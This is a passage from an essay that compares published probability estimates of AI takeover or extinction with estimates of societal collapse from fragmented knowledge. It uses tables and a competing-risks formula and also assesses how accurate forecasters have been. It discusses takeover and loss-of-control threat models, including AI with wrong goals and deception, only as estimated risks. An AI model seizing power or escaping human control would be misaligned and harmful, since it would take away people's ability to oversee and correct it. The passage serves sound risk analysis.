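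Converting these figures to yearly rates makes them easier to compare. If the danger is the same every year, a probability p over T years corresponds to a rate of

r = −ln(1 − p)/T

| Who | Outcome | Probability | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment by AI within 100 years | 5% | 0.05% |
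| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years | 10% | 0.11% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction by AI within ten years | Over 10% | Over 1% |
| Duvenaud, 2025 | "Doom" by 2100 | 70–80% | 1.6–2.1% |

Ord and Hubinger both gave estimates of around 10 per cent, but Hubinger's implies an annual risk about ten times as high over the next ten years. The last column assumes that the risk is constant, which few of these people believe, so it only puts their estimates on a common scale. Irving's estimate cannot go in the table because it has no time limit.

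### Numbers for a breakdown of society

Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated the risk of a catastrophe short of extinction, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 9 per cent from all causes and 2.1 per cent from AI. Experts put it at 20 per cent from all causes, and the AI experts put it at 12 per cent from AI.

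The two groups therefore seem to disagree about the ranking as well as the size of the danger. Superforecasters attribute most of the risk to something other than AI, while the experts' figures suggest that AI accounts for more than half. Subtracting one median from another does not give an exact answer, especially when different experts answered the two questions.

Mass death is also a poor measure of collapse. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europeans within about five years, and most of their kingdoms survived. A society could also lose its government, commerce and skilled trades over twenty years without losing a tenth of its people in any five-year period. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has a series of questions with a similar threshold about whether the cause would be nuclear war, biotechnology, AI or something else. Fragmented knowledge is not one of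 the named causes. It would probably do its damage by making a war or pandemic worse, in which case forecasters would count the deaths under war or disease.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is more directly relevant. It reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts about 24 AI risks, with each expert rating the ones they knew about. The experts estimated a 12.8 per cent chance that false information made or spread by AI would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are. Their estimate for dangerous AI capabilities, which include deception and the ability to design weapons, was 21.5 per cent. Another of the 24 risks was the loss of "consensus reality", which is close to the lost agreement described earlier. The experts gave every risk at least a 5 per cent chance of causing catastrophe even if people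 take sensible precautions.

But "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy. False information could meet this definition by starting one large banking panic, without any society collapsing. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

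The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks more than thirty risks by severity, not probability, based on a survey of people from business, government, universities and other fields. Over the next two years, misinformation and disinformation rank second and harm from AI ranks thirtieth. Over ten years, misinformation and disinformation rank fourth and harm from AI ranks fifth, while social polarisation falls from third to ninth.

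The ranking suggests that false information is the nearer danger and that AI is catching up, but it doesn't measure how probable either one is. The risk in second place would rank the same whether it had a 60 per cent or a 6 per cent chance of causing serious harm. The categories also overlap, and the report suggests that AI may rank low in the short term partly because people count its harms under misinformation or war.

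### Why worry is not probability

AI Impacts came closest to a direct comparison when it asked researchers how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In the December 2024 round, 83 per cent of researchers said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserves substantial or extreme concern, and 46 per cent said the same of powerful AI with the wrong goals.

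Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may worry people because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both. The answers do not separate these reasons, so they do not establish that researchers think a breakdown of shared knowledge is nearly twice as likely as a takeover. A researcher can worry a great deal about false information because it is already spreading, yet still think it will never bring down a society.

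The 83 per cent is also a share of people, not a probability. It would be the same if every one of those people gave a collapse through false information a one in a thousand chance. And the question puts a cause, the spread of false information, alongside something much closer to an outcome.

Other surveys show that people can think a disaster quite possible and still worry more about something else. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports on a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. Asked for the main danger of the next ten years, 28.2 per cent chose effects on society such as concentrated power, economic upheaval and weaker institutions, and fewer chose AI with the wrong goals. Yet over 40 per cent of the same researchers gave an AI-caused catastrophe this century at least a 10 per cent chance. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 researchers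 in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their chief concern.

### Which catastrophe comes first

Even with good estimates of both dangers, one could not simply put them side by side, because whichever happens first may prevent the other. Suppose takeover has a yearly rate of a and societal collapse has a yearly rate of b. The chance that neither has happened after t years is e^(−(a+b)t), so the chance that at least one has happened is 1 minus that. Takeover comes first in a share a/(a + b) of those cases. Therefore

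P(takeover first by t) = a/(a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a+b)t))

Replacing the a on top of the fraction with b gives the probability that collapse comes first.

Suppose, for illustration, that the annual rates are 0.3 per cent for takeover and 0.2 per cent for collapse. The chance that either happens within 75 years is then 1 − e^(−0.375), or about 31.3 per cent. Takeover comes first in three-fifths of those cases, which gives it a probability of 18.8 per cent, and collapse comes first in two-fifths, which gives it 12.5 per cent. Each probability is lower than it would be without the other danger (20.1 per cent for takeover and 13.9 per cent for collapse) because some futures that would have ended in takeover end in collapse first, and the other way round.

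The formula assumes that neither danger changes the other's rate before it happens. This assumption is doubtful if fragmented knowledge makes people worse at stopping a takeover.

The estimates so far include collapses from which people recover. If only one collapse in twenty is permanent, the chance of a permanent one falls to about 0.6 per cent, and takeover is thirty times as likely. If, in addition, fragmented knowledge causes only one collapse in five, the chance of a permanent collapse from that cause is a little over 0.1 per cent.

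The same test should apply to takeover. Takeover is permanent by definition, but someone who estimates a rate of 0.3 per cent may be counting any seizure of power by AI, including one that people reverse after a few years. Takeover would still be more probable than permanent collapse if at least one seizure in thirty lasted. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument thought that a permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe only 40 per cent of the time. That would reduce 18.8 per cent to 7.5, which would still leave takeover well ahead.

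Defining catastrophe by the number of deaths lowers the probability of takeover more than that of collapse, because a takeover that killed no one would not count. The table shows the effect of this and other changes. The third row uses another invented assumption, that one in five takeovers and one in two collapses would kill at least a quarter of humanity.

| What changes | Takeover first | Collapse first |
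|---|---|---|
| Nothing | **18.8%** | 12.5% |
| Only permanent collapses count | **18.8%** | 0.6% |
| Both must kill a quarter of humanity | 3.8% | **6.3%** |
| Takeover has a rate of 0.1% instead of 0.3% | 6.7% | **13.4%** |
| Takeover is impossible for the first 25 years | 12.6% | **13.3%** |
| The same, but over 100 years | **17.8%** | 16.8% |

With constant rates, takeover is 1.5 times as likely as collapse in this example over any period. The length of the period can change the ranking only when the rates change over time, as in the last two rows. Someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive late should rank collapse slightly ahead over 75 years and takeover slightly ahead over a century.

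The published estimates can replace the invented rate for takeover, although they measure slightly different things. If the rate of collapse is 0.2 per cent, the AI disaster is more likely than collapse on Hubinger's and Duvenaud's figures, but less likely on those of Ord, the AI researchers and everyone in the tournament. If only permanent collapses count, their rate is 0.01 per cent, and every estimate in the earlier table except the superforecasters' is higher. Requiring a collapse to be permanent therefore changes the ranking for more of these people than anything they are likely to learn about AI in the next few years would.

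The collapse rate of 0.2 per cent a year is still a guess. It is not absurd, since the tournament's figures for the death of a tenth of humanity correspond to between 0.12 and 0.29 per cent a year, but those figures cover every cause of death, including AI. The rate for collapse through fragmented knowledge alone would have to be lower than the rate for all collapses, and nobody knows by how much.

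### How good the forecasters are

Experts and superforecasters have both underestimated the speed of AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025.

Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 expected AI to take about 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals and 27 years to solve famous open problems. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, and mathematicians will need time to judge them, but the forecast of 2045 for journal-worthy theorems already looks far too late.

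These mistakes are some reason to think that dangerous AI will arrive sooner than the forecasters expected, and so to raise their estimates of the probability of takeover this century. They do not show how much to raise the estimates, because a forecaster who underestimated how fast AI would learn mathematics may still be right that people will keep control of it.

The forecasters' answers also depend too much on how the question is asked. In the 2024 survey, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but every occupation only by 2098. Occupations are presumably made up of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates gave estimates of the existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower if they first saw the odds of some very unlikely events. Researchers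 are used to working with probabilities and may be less easy to sway, but a median of 5 or 10 per cent might have been lower if they had seen such odds first.

If humanity survives to 2100, that will not settle whose estimate of extinction was best. The superforecasters gave survival a probability of 99.62 per cent and the AI experts gave it 97 per cent, a ratio of 1.03, so survival would be only very slight evidence that the superforecasters had been right. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. He also told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

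Forecasters can be tested on smaller events that would have to precede either catastrophe. Duvenaud says the head of Metaculus and others are working on an index of gradual disempowerment, which would turn vague claims about people losing influence into questions with checkable answers. He expects this to be hard because someone has to define what it means for a group of people to want something and not get it. A similar index for fragmented knowledge could include questions such as how many engineers in a country have restarted a power grid, or how many people on both sides of politics would accept the same report on a blackout.
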